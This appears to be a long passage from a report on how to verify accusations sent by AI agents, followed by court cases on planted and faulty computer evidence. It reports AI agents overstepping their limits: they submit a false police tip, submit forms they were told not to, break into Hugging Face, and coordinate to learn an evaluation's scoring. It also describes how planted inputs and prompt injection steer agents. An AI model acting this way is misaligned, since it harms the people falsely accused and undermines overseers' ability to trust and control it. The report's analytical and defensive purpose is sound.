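Anthropic had a transcript of the run, since it later used one to interpret what the agent had done. The tip went unnoticed because nobody had examined that transcript, and hashes or signatures would not have changed this. A person or an automated check could have found the tip the same night in any of several records.

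The tool-call record would have been the quickest way to catch this. A test that produces example tasks has no reason to send anything to a police department, so a simple rule could have stopped the agent before it submitted a form to an unapproved site. Anthropic told the police that it had ended this testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also says that its new safeguards blocked every case in the report in testing. That test is modest because the company already knew about those cases.

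The police had the page, so they could have compared the tip with it and seen that the tip referred to a description the page did not contain. That would have been reason for suspicion but not proof, because a real witness might have read a description in a newspaper.

The website's server may also have recorded the sender's network address and browser type. An address in a data center would suggest automated software, although a witness using a privacy service can look the same. A site that promises anonymity may have good reasons not to keep such data.

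The most useful addition would have been a signed label on the request that identified the sender as an automated agent and named its operator. The police could then have dismissed the tip immediately, because a language model can't remember seeing someone on a street. They could also have called Anthropic the next morning. Human witnesses could still have stayed anonymous, since their tips would carry no label. But the label depends on the operator's cooperation, so a missing label would not show that a person had sent the tip.

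#### A perfect record of a false statement

If the harness had kept a hash chain, a witness had countersigned a checkpoint at 11:28 p.m., and the police website had returned a signed receipt with a hash of the form, the police could have proved which text arrived, when, and from whose software, though the tip would still have been false.

A record of the whole run would have been more useful, because it would have shown where the agent got its information. The agent had a web page that described no suspect and an instruction to perform example tasks, neither of which supports the claim to have seen someone. The regulator in the building firm's case can likewise search the log for the input behind each factual claim in the report. If there isn't one, either the agent invented the claim or the log is incomplete.

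The same report describes other forms that Claude models should not have submitted. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In both cases the websites' records would show ordinary submissions, and only the transcript, which includes the pages the model received, can show that the agent mistook one page for another.

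Outsiders can't check most of these cases against a second record. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic withheld the names of the outside organizations at the request of some of them. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police published their own statement. On the same day, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

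### The alleged email from ChatGPT to the FBI

In September 2026 a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's own Gmail account. The claim is unverified, and the public knows of it only from screenshots of a deleted post. The deletion does not indicate whether the claim is true, because people delete true stories that attract unwelcome attention as well as invented ones that others question.

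In Philadelphia, the sender and the recipient both confirmed the message. Here, a reader has only a picture of someone's description of an email, which anyone could have made in a few minutes. If the email exists, though, four parties could hold records of it:

| Holder | Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The conversation with ChatGPT, and the copy in the "Sent" folder | What the email said, and whether the user had asked for it, if the copies are complete and unedited |
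| OpenAI | The conversation and the tool-call record on its own servers | Whether the model called an email tool, with what text, and whether the user approved the call |
| Google | Records of activity in the Gmail account | Whether the email left the account, and perhaps whether a connected app or a person in a browser sent it |
| The FBI | The email as it arrived, with all its headers | Whether Google's servers signed this text, and when it arrived |

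The DKIM signature on the FBI's copy could show that the email was real, but not whether ChatGPT or the user had sent it.

Google's and OpenAI's records together could settle that question. If Google recorded that the message came through ChatGPT's connection to the account, and OpenAI recorded a tool call with the same text a moment earlier, the model almost certainly sent it.

The conversation matters just as much, because a user could have told ChatGPT to write to the FBI and then posted only the part where it reported doing so. The email, the signature and the tool call would all be genuine, even though the agent had not acted on its own. Only the earlier messages and any standing instructions or memories that affected the model would reveal this.

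If Google or OpenAI found no trace of an email, that would count against the claim only if their records still covered the date in question. A copy missing from the "Sent" folder would be very weak evidence, because the user or the agent could have deleted it. Without any of these records, the claim is undecidable in Zhao's sense, and a reader has no basis for counting it as a case of an agent reporting its user.

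### Two hotlines for agents

The operators of the Philadelphia site expected tips from people, whereas the AI Contact Hotline and agenthotline.ai, which both date from September 2026, are reporting channels for AI agents. Staff at such a hotline would not assume that every message came from a human witness, but a person could pretend to be an agent. For example, a colleague with a grudge against the building firm's manager could write a report in the style of a language model, hoping that readers would take it for a neutral machine's finding.

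What the recipient can verify depends on what comes with the report. If the report is only a plain-text message, the hotline can establish only when it arrived and from which network address. It can't verify a model name given in the message, because any sender could have typed it. An account or access key would link several reports to the same holder, but the holder could be a person, and could switch to another model between reports.

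The hotline could confirm that a particular model wrote the report only with an attestation or a signed statement from the company that runs the model. It would also need the original emails, pages and files to check the accusation. If the agent sends only a summary, the hotline has to ask the operator for the originals, and the operator may be the accused.

A hotline can, without help from anyone else, return a signed receipt with the time and a hash of the agent's report. If the hotline later replaced the agent's words with a stronger accusation, the text would no longer match the receipt. If the agent's harness stores the receipt and the full text, the accused can also find out exactly what the agent alleged.

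### What investigators found in agents' transcripts

Other incidents in 2026 show how much investigators can learn when they obtain the transcripts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face gave the first public account on 16 July, although OpenAI's agents had been generating evidence of the attack for days. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

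METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the agents' actions and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, and less to steal the answers.

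Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own servers, which would show the intrusion but not the discussions behind it. A single agent's transcript would not have been enough either, because that agent may have received its plan from another agent, just as the building firm's agent might have received a suspicion about the manager from another program. A recipient who asks for the log behind an accusation should therefore also ask which other agents could send messages to the accusing agent.

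METR's conclusion about motives is less certain than its count of messages, because investigators have to infer motives from what agents wrote and did. Models sometimes leave the real cause of a decision out of their written reasoning. An outside reviewer also depends on the developer for the transcripts and can't easily tell whether any are missing.

#### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

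On 23 July Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Its scenarios used fictional targets, such as the internal systems of a made-up company. The models were told they had no internet access, but some test environments were connected by mistake. Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organization. Those six runs were about one in every 23,500, so someone reading a random sample would have been unlikely to find them.

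Anthropic's first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access, but it missed a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A wider search turned up a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside party's system in January. Anthropic did not discover this incident until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The 481 million transcripts in that title are about 3,400 times the number in the first review.

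The record of the January break-in existed all along, but the first search missed it because of a mistake in choosing which transcripts to read. Keeping every transcript in a Merkle tree with countersigned checkpoints would not have prevented this. Someone who is told "we searched our logs and found nothing" therefore needs to know how the company chose which logs to search.

Choosing which runs to review is especially difficult when the settings are wrong. If staff believe that an evaluation has no internet access, they may leave it out of a search for runs that reached the internet. Searching a gateway's record of outgoing connections would work better, since it would include the runs that connected by mistake. Even a perfect search of the cybersecurity runs would have missed the Philadelphia tip, which the agent sent five days before the review began, because that test had nothing to do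 with cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* helps explain why evaluations need close monitoring. The company's released models have classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. Cybersecurity evaluators work with those safeguards reduced to measure what a model can do. The evaluations also reward persistence and run many thousands of times. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behavior.

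#### What Claude said it believed

Anthropic's first account of the incidents relied on what Claude had said it believed about its situation. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic acknowledged this and also looked at the models' actions. Claude Mythos 5 had said it believed it was in a simulation, but its actions were consistent with knowing that it was not. Anthropic released the transcript, so outsiders can judge this interpretation.

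A recipient may want to know whether an agent took its accusation seriously. If the building firm's agent wrote "this is probably a test" before it contacted the regulator, the log proves that it wrote those words, but the regulator should also check whether it acted as if it believed them. An agent that looked up the regulator's real address and checked that the message had arrived was behaving as if someone would read it.

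Investigators can make this comparison only while they can read what a model writes before it acts. A Senate letter has raised concern about the loss of readable reasoning. If future models reason in a form people can't follow, a tool-call record will still show that an agent searched a mailbox and sent a message. But it would be much harder to discover a case like Philadelphia, where the transcript suggests the agent was making up an example, or to distinguish it from a deliberate lie.

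### Reports by a developer's own staff

An arrest in Florida on 30 September 2026 belongs to a different category, although people could easily describe it, too, as AI reporting someone to the police. Automated software flagged a user's activity, and the developer's staff made the report. The model the user was talking to did not decide to contact anyone.

Police can check more when a company's staff make the report. The company can preserve the conversation, identify the account and answer questions, and an employee can explain what the software flagged and why they considered it serious. The police in Philadelphia had a form with no name on it and did not know there was a company to ask.

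The evidence is also more direct, because the company usually has the user's own words exactly as they reached its servers. When the alleged wrongdoing is something the user typed, the police, unlike the building firm's regulator, don't have to trace it through a mailbox or a file store.

The police still have to find out who was using the account. They also need the whole conversation, not just the flagged passage, since a threat may be a line from a story the user was writing. A human reviewer can catch such mistakes before the company contacts the police. A person would probably have noticed, for example, that sugar in candy is not a crime. But a reviewer who sees only the flagged lines, under a label such as "violent threat", may agree with the software, so the police should ask the company what its reviewer read.

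## Court cases about planted files and faulty computer records

Courts dealt with planted files and faulty computer records long before AI agents could accuse anyone. In three well-documented cases, from India, Turkey and Britain, people went to prison because of files or accounts that looked sound. Investigators later found what was wrong with the records in each case, so we can ask how much a tamper-evident log would have helped.

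### Bhima Koregaon: letters on a hacked laptop

On 1 January 2018, violence broke out near Bhima Koregaon, a village in Maharashtra, India. Police in Pune blamed a group of activists, lawyers and academics, and accused them of conspiring with banned Maoist rebels. On 17 April they seized the laptop of one activist, Rona Wilson, and found letters on it that seemed to prove the conspiracy. They arrested him in June, and fifteen other people over the next two years or so.

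In February 2021 Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm working for the defence, reported that someone had used malware to plant the letters there. Scroll.in's *Bhima Koregaon* reports at least ten planted letters. A second report found 22 more planted files, according to the journalist Jalihal.

#### How Arsenal traced the files

The attack began about 22 months before the police seized the laptop, when Wilson received an email with a link that seemed to lead to the file-sharing service Dropbox. Firstpost's *An idiot's guide to Bhima Koregaon hacking allegations* explains that the link led to a different server, which installed a program called NetWire. NetWire gave its operator full remote control of the laptop.

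Arsenal found the ten letters in a hidden folder. That alone proves little, since a real conspirator might hide letters too. But Windows keeps traces of which programs have run and which program started which, and Arsenal used these to reconstruct how individual files had arrived. Scroll.in's *In Bhima Koregaon case, new forensic report* gives the sequence for one of the 22 files, a PDF about a meeting, on 11 January 2018:

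1. At 5:04 p.m., after someone logged in, NetWire started automatically.
2. The attacker opened a command prompt, a window for typing instructions to the computer.
3. Between 5:10 and 5:12 p.m. the attacker unpacked three files into a hidden folder, one of which contained the PDF. The unpacking program was a common tool, temporarily installed and renamed "Adobe.exe".

Arsenal also found a command that the attacker had mistyped and then corrected. An owner saving a PDF on his own laptop would have no obvious reason to do any of this.

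NetWire also logged what Wilson did, such as the websites he visited, the passwords he entered and the emails he wrote, and these logs later helped expose the attack. According to The Wire, Arsenal built its own tools to find and decrypt them, and recovered full or partial logs for 57 days between late 2016 and the day of the seizure.

Two other findings also suggest that the files were planted. According to Jalihal, Arsenal concluded that nobody who used the laptop directly had ever created, opened or used the 22 files. Some of the letters also came from a newer version of Microsoft Word than the one on Wilson's laptop. The second finding is weak by itself, because people often receive documents from others who have newer software.

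The Washington Post asked three outside experts to review the first report, and all three considered its conclusions valid, according to SabrangIndia's *Bhima Koregaon case*. In July 2021, Arsenal found that attackers had also compromised the laptop of Surendra Gadling, a lawyer among the accused. Arsenal traced the infection to a February 2016 email (The Register, 2021).

The Quint's *Malware Used to Plant Evidence in Bhima Koregaon Accused’s Laptop?* quotes Arsenal's description of the attacker's main goals as "surveillance and incriminating document delivery". Arsenal did not name the attacker. The Polis Project's *How an unsophisticated malware attack became India’s biggest state-sponsored cybercrime* attributes the campaign to a group with state support, but evidence that someone planted a file doesn't show who that person worked for.

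#### The prosecution's answer

The National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism agency, took over the case in 2020. It rejected Arsenal's findings, saying that a government laboratory had examined the laptop and found no malware. It also argued that the courts should not consider Arsenal's report before the trial because the report was not part of the charge sheet. The NIA said it had other documents and witnesses as well.

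The laboratory's result doesn't refute Arsenal's, because a standard scan can miss malware and Arsenal had to write special software to read NetWire's logs. But Arsenal worked for the defence, and the prosecution has not had the chance to cross-examine Arsenal's experts at trial.

The Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail in January 2025 because he had spent more than six years in custody and his trial had not begun. It did not decide whether anyone had planted the files, and no court had ruled on Arsenal's findings by then. Another of the accused, the 84-year-old priest Stan Swamy, had died in custody in 2021.

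#### What an agent's log would have shown

Suppose an agent had been sorting the files on Wilson's laptop in March 2018, opened the hidden folder and sent the letters to the police. Even if its log had passed every check, it would have been strong evidence only that the letters were on the laptop, which nobody disputes.

Part of Arsenal's argument that the files were planted is that nobody at the laptop had opened them. An agent that opened them might have left the same traces as a person, and an investigator could have mistaken these for Wilson's, making the planting harder to detect. A faithful log with exact times would help the investigator separate the agent's actions from Wilson's.

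Logs from before the PDF appeared could have been more useful. If the agent had listed the folder's contents every evening and sent a checkpoint outside the computer, an investigator could have seen that the PDF was missing on 10 January and present on 11 January, and looked for malware activity between those two listings. The log still couldn't have shown who put the file there, because a program that controls the owner's account can look like the owner.

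A recipient given incriminating files from someone's computer should ask for a complete copy of the disk as well as the agent's log. Arsenal found its evidence in parts of the disk that an agent reading documents would never open.

### Sledgehammer: a font from 2007 in documents from 2003

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf published what appeared to be a 2003 army plan, code-named *Balyoz* (Sledgehammer), to overthrow the government. *Computer Forensics Uncovers Evidence Tampering in Sledgehammer and Ergenekon Cases*, a Meetup notice for a talk about Arsenal's work on this case and a related one, mentions plans to bomb mosques and shoot down a fighter jet. Prosecutors charged hundreds of officers, based mainly on files on CDs that an anonymous source had supplied.

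The incriminating files came with genuine military documents and recordings from a seminar the army held in March 2003. The defendants argued that someone had mixed the two to make the forgeries more convincing. *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler, 2012), published on a website that supports the defence, sets out this argument.

#### What the examiners found

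In *Forged digital forensics report*, an online discussion among forensic specialists, one of the examiners explains that the dates on the discs and inside the documents all pointed to 2002 or 2003. The dates also matched the versions of the software that had last saved the documents and burned the CDs, so anyone who checked only the metadata would have had no reason to doubt them.

The defence asked Arsenal to look further. According to Boston University, an examiner named Cherne and her colleagues went through the documents' raw data and found a reference to the typeface Calibri. Cherne spent weeks tracking down knowledgeable people at Microsoft and testing versions of Office in use in 2003, and learned that Calibri had not reached the public until 2007.

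According to the Chelsea Record, 71 Word and Excel documents referred to Calibri, Cambria or similar fonts that did not exist in 2003, and nine PowerPoint files contained a type of XML (a format for structured data) that did not exist then either. Arsenal concluded that someone had forged the dates of at least 76 documents on the two CDs with the coup plans.

These documents had last-saved dates from 2003 or earlier and were on discs that supposedly dated from the same period, so an innocent re-save is unlikely to explain their references to Calibri. If an officer had opened a 2003 document in 2008 and saved it again, the new version of Word could have added a reference to the font. But the document would then normally have a last-saved date of 2008, and it could not be on a CD burned in 2003. The most likely explanation is that someone wrote the documents with Office 2007 or later, then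 saved them with an older version on a computer whose clock was set to 2003.

The defendants did not need forensic software to find other errors. Some of the documents used names that companies and institutions did not have until years after 2003.

#### The convictions and the acquittals

Arsenal's findings were public by March 2012. In September the trial court convicted more than 300 officers anyway and sentenced the three most senior to 20 years each. An appeals court upheld 237 of the convictions in October 2013.

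In June 2014 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had been unfair, partly because of how the judges had handled the defence's objections to the digital evidence. The officers were free within days, and in March 2015 the court in a new trial acquitted all 236 remaining defendants.

The evidence of forgery hardly changed between the convictions and the acquittals. But in late 2013 the government fell out with the followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, and then accused them of fabricating the case through allies in the police and the courts. That break probably helped the officers as much as Arsenal's report did, although the report gave the new court a solid reason to acquit them.

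#### What a timestamp could have settled

A forger working in 2007 or later could not have obtained a trusted timestamp from 2003. But as with the scaffold certificate, a missing timestamp would have been evidence against the documents only if the army had timestamped all its plans at the time.

A timestamp from January 2010 would have shown that nobody changed the files after the newspaper received them, which would have ruled out tampering by the police or the prosecutors. It would not have exposed the forgery, because the forger had finished before then.

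The building firm's certificate, dated 3 March, raises the same problem. If the PDF contains a trace of software released on 15 March, the regulator knows that someone produced or changed the file after the date on it. The regulator can look for such traces only if the harness saved the original file. Many tools extract a document's text for the model and discard the rest, including fonts and internal codes. An agent that had read the Sledgehammer plans this way could have logged every word correctly but lost the evidence that they were forged.

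### Horizon: accounts that were wrong from the start

Subpostmasters run many of Britain's post office branches under contract with the Post Office, a state-owned company. From around 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon used each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office demanded that they pay the shortfall. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

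PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. A lower figure of about 700 is also common and usually refers to cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. There were only 90 convictions in the eleven years before 1999, most of them after the first branches began using Horizon in 1996. The rise from about eight convictions a year to more than fifty could have prompted someone to ask whether subpostmasters had suddenly become dishonest or the new software was faulty.

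#### The 2019 judgment and the inquiry

Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, told the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the Post Office kept defending Horizon. A group of 555 subpostmasters then sued. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls.

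Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon in the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) on 16 December 2019. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's summary, he found that errors in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls like those the subpostmasters had described. The original version "was not remotely robust", and there was a "material risk" that it had produced false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

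The judge considered later versions of Horizon much better. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), an internal Post Office paper that the inquiry published, lists one positive finding, that the current system was "relatively robust". Otherwise, according to the paper, the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point".

This result depended on Fujitsu's own fault records. Its engineers had written reports on Horizon errors for years, while subpostmasters on trial could see only their own branch's figures. A manager accused by an agent would be in a similar position if the company that supplies the harness kept its list of known faults secret. The regulator should ask for that list along with the log.

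The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the company maintained that its data were always accurate. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. A police investigation continues.

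Parliament quashed most of the convictions through an act of 24 May 2024. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, Lord Beamish described a postmistress prosecuted in 1998 who had received the letter overturning her conviction only that weekend (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

#### A signature on a wrong balance

One of Horizon's faults came to light in 2015 at the branch in Dalmellington, a Scottish village. The branch sent £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet, and Horizon recorded its arrival four times:

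Cash according to Horizon: 4 × £8,000 = £32,000
Cash that arrived: £8,000
False shortfall: £32,000 − £8,000 = £24,000

If Horizon had signed each transaction, linked the transactions in a hash chain and sent a checkpoint to an outside witness every evening, the signatures on all four entries would have been valid, because Horizon did record the cash four times. A prosecutor could have told a jury, correctly, that the accounts were exactly as the computer had written them. The £24,000 figure would still have been false, and the subpostmaster would have found it even harder to dispute.

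Signatures could have helped with Horizon's other problem, the changes that Fujitsu staff made remotely. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that Fujitsu had an office that altered their balances and corrected the software (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions*). If each branch had signed its entries with a key that only it held, a transaction added by Fujitsu would have lacked the branch's signature.

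Someone had to compare two records of the same event to find the error at Dalmellington. The main branch's record showed £8,000 sent once, while the outlet's showed it received four times. Dai and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find false entries in agents' logs. But two records from the same faulty software may agree and both be wrong.

#### The presumption that computers work correctly

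English law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that courts instead presume, without evidence to the contrary, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" (quoted in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, 2020). The Commission counted computers as mechanical instruments.

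Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Since then, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless the other side produces evidence that it wasn't. According to PLC Magazine, the party who has to produce this evidence often knows the least about the system. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that computer scientists don't accept a general presumption that software is reliable.

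Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a software fault at the courts service of England and Wales that made evidence disappear, or seem to disappear, and the cover-up that followed.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), on changing the presumption. The ministry considered keeping the presumption for material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs, but not for evidence generated by software, including AI. The party relying on software-generated evidence might then have to prove that the software worked.

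Under the proposed distinction, a court might have to treat entries in the same agent's log differently, because the log does not fit neatly into either type. In the building firm's log, entry 3 is a captured email and entry 8 is an accusation that an AI model generated. The harness that wrote both entries is software that can also fail.

The government's main worry about changing the presumption is delay, because nearly every prosecution now uses digital evidence. In its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice also blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no change to the presumption could prevent. This is fair about the Post Office's conduct, but the ministry acknowledges in the same release that changing the presumption could make it easier for defendants to examine the computer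 evidence against them.

In the House of Lords in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 but withdrew the proposal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed, and also withdrew, a milder version under which a court would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament reports that Lord Arbuthnot had the impression from a meeting that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, and that he complained this left an "absurdity" in place.

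The bill became law on 29 April 2026 without either proposal. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June include no discussion of computer evidence, so the presumption apparently still applied in mid-2026. At the same meeting, the committee agreed that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because judges decide that under the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so new rules might make it easier to challenge a computer record without abolishing the presumption.

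Lord Arbuthnot argued that other countries have stricter requirements and their courts still function. One of his examples was India, where a party must authenticate digital evidence through a formal procedure. However, confirming where a file came from would not protect someone in Wilson's position, because the letters did come from his laptop.

### Three ways for a well-kept record to mislead

| Case | What was false | Why the record looked sound | What exposed the problem |
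|---|---|---|---|
| Bhima Koregaon, according to Arsenal | The apparent origin of the letters | The laptop really did contain them | Traces of the programs that had put them there |
| Sledgehammer | The dates of the documents | The visible dates and software versions agreed with each other | Fonts and file formats from later years |
| Horizon | The amount of cash a branch should hold | Horizon stored what its own software had calculated | Fujitsu's fault records and other records of the same transactions |

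The building firm's log could contain all three problems at once. The regulator would have to check the manager's computer and mail account for a planted email, the original PDF for a false date, and the register's own fault reports for a lost record.

These selected cases do not show how often people plant files or accounting software fails. They are well known because the attacker left traces, the forger overlooked a font and Fujitsu kept fault reports. If someone planted a file without making such a mistake, the case would probably look like an ordinary conviction.

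## What authenticated inputs cannot establish about the alleged wrongdoing

Suppose the safety regulator has the best record the methods described so far could produce. Witnesses countersigned the building firm's log on 2 April, and outside records show that nothing is missing from it. An attestation shows that the model received every input in full and wrote the report itself. The mail host confirms that the email of 24 March left the manager's account, and the inspector's copy has a valid signature from the firm's domain.

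The regulator then knows what the agent read and wrote. The manager may still be innocent, because each explanation in this table could account for the same eight entries.

| What remains open | An innocent story that fits the log |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the email | An office assistant answers the manager's routine mail and sent the request without asking him. |
| Whether someone planted it | A foreman who expected to lose his job sent it from the manager's unlocked computer, knowing that the agent would soon go through the mailbox. |
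| Whether the documents are true | The register does have the certificate, but a clerk swapped two digits of its number. |
| Whether anyone acted on the email | The inspector had already dated the certificate on site and never read the request. |
| What the manager knew and intended | The foreman had told him that the inspector came on 3 March. The visit was on 10 March, but the manager believed the date was right. |
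| Whether an explanation lies outside the agent's view | The inspector had lost his diary and phoned to ask which day he had visited. The email was the manager's answer. |
| Whether the act breaks a rule | The rules call for the date of the inspection, not the date of issue, so the manager asked for the correct date. |

Further evidence could settle some of these points. The inspector can say whether he read the email, and the register's staff can search for a mistyped number. The manager's belief is harder to establish, because no record shows it directly. Zhao notes that even when every record is present, the records can't establish what a person understood or intended, or who is legally responsible. In the example of the email tx-23, the missing grant proves a policy violation, but it doesn't show that the user never wanted to send the email.

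A document's words are sometimes good evidence of intent. If the manager had added "nobody needs to know that you weren't there", the regulator would have little doubt about what he meant. But Entry 3 contains only the request for a date.

The last row of the table is a question about rules, and an agent can get it wrong even when it has every fact right, as did the models that reported a company for dumping clean water. Zhao notes that records can't settle whether someone followed a rule that depends on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information". The same is true of a rule against backdating. Software can compare the date on the certificate with the date of the email, but someone has to decide whether the difference misled anyone and whether the rules forbid it.

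### Who can write to what the agent reads

A *planted input* is material that someone places where an agent will find it, in order to make a person look guilty or to trigger a report. Many people can do this without ever dealing with the agent directly:

| Who | What they could leave for the agent | What would still pass a check |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | A false note of a meeting, in the shared files | The file host's record of the upload |
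| Correspondents | An email that refers to an order the manager never gave | The signature of the sender's domain |
| Website owners and visitors | A review that accuses the firm of faking certificates | A notary's proof that the site served this page |
| Intruders | A letter in the manager's own folders | The log and its checkpoints |
| Testers | A practice file about an invented fraud, which nobody deleted | The log and its checkpoints |

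An incoming email is the easiest of these to plant, because the sender needs no access to the firm. A subcontractor with a grievance could write to the manager, "As you asked, I told the inspector to put 3 March on it." The manager may never have asked for anything, and the agent may read the message before he does.

Attackers can also plant misleading content in many places on websites. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of six sites, including Gmail, LinkedIn and Amazon, chosen because users can edit so much of what appears on them, such as reviews, comments, posts and profiles. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attackers could mislead three real web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, through page data that the agents trusted.

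Testers don't intend to harm anyone, but their material can also lead to a false report. If an agent in a simulated company had a working email tool, a real regulator could receive a detailed report about a firm that doesn't exist. The regulator could discover the mistake by looking up the firm. A practice file left in the shared folders of a real firm would be more dangerous, because the people and addresses in the report would all be real.

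If someone plants false material before anyone signs it, every signature still verifies. The mail server, the harness and the witness each handle the material correctly. The letters on Rona Wilson's laptop would also have passed every check.

Comparing the accusation with the evidence doesn't expose planted material either, because a forger writes a planted email to support the accusation. Slavkovik and colleagues say that any system for disclosures by machines needs protection against false reports and deliberate manipulation, but their test of whether the account fits the evidence can't provide that protection when a forger supplied the evidence.

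### False facts and instructions to accuse

Some planted material gives the agent false facts and lets the model draw its own conclusion. Other material contains an instruction, such as a sentence telling any AI system that reads the file to report the manager. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, draw this distinction for AI systems that help investigators examine seized computers. False facts can also mislead human readers, but only a model will follow an instruction it finds in the evidence. One possible attacker they consider is a third party who wants to frame someone. This person needs no access to the investigation, because the material can be planted before it begins.

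Most defences target instructions. One method marks all outside text so that the model can distinguish it from its actual instructions. In the test that Breitinger and colleagues cite, this reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Marking doesn't help against a false statement, because the agent is supposed to use outside text as information. Another defence flags text that takes control of the model, but not text that only makes a false claim.

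However, false claims don't always change a model's judgment. Breitinger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which planted comments, claiming that someone had already checked a computer program, did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models that reviewed the code. This may be partly because a model that examines code can check such a claim against the code itself, but the building firm's agent can't visit the scaffold to check claims about it.

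A regulator who has the log should find it much easier to detect an instruction to contact the authorities than a false fact. The log contains the text that the model received, and a scaffold certificate has no reason to include such an instruction. The regulator has to search that text as well as look at the page, because a document can contain words that a person can't see but that text-extraction software passes to the model. If the regulator finds such an instruction, the agent's decision to send a report is not evidence of wrongdoing. The accusation could still be true, so the regulator would have to judge it on the remaining evidence.

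Planted text can also affect the regulator's own software. Breitinger and colleagues showed that text planted on a seized device could change the conclusion an AI system reported after analyzing it. If the regulator asks a model to summarize the log, the planted text reaches a second model. Agreement between that model and the agent is then not independent confirmation, because the same text may have influenced both.

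An agent may also accept an accusation simply because someone makes it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which a message, a file or another part of the agent's environment contained a false claim that the agent's finished work had caused a later problem. The facts that would have refuted the claim were in systems the agent couldn't reach, but its files contained evidence that the work was sound. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. One model damaged correct work in 60% of runs, the highest rate of the 14. Stronger models often damaged correct work even after finding the evidence that supported it.

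These percentages don't apply to accusations against a user, because the accused in the experiment was the agent itself. Still, Mao and colleagues found that pressure from someone in authority was among the riskiest conditions, and such pressure could easily arise at a firm. If one of the owners wrote that the manager was known for faking certificates, the agent might accept this as fact and read the email of 24 March accordingly. The facts that would clear him might be in a paper diary in the site office.

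### A worked example with invented numbers

How much authentication changes the probability of guilt depends on how often innocent people have incriminating documents. As an invented example, suppose one manager in 1,000 has ordered a backdated certificate. An agent has a 0.5 chance of finding a document like entry 3 if the manager is guilty, and a 0.005 chance if the manager is innocent. The 0.005 covers documents the agent invented, entries someone altered, planted emails, and genuine emails with a harmless explanation.

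The probability of guilt, given such a document, is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.09

Suppose there are 100,000 managers, of whom about 100 are guilty. Agents find a document on 50 of the guilty managers and on about 500 of the 99,900 innocent ones. The regulator would receive roughly 550 documents, of which 50, or 9%, are about guilty managers.

Now suppose that authentication rules out invention and alteration, and that these account for 0.003 of the 0.005. Genuine documents always pass the check. The calculation becomes

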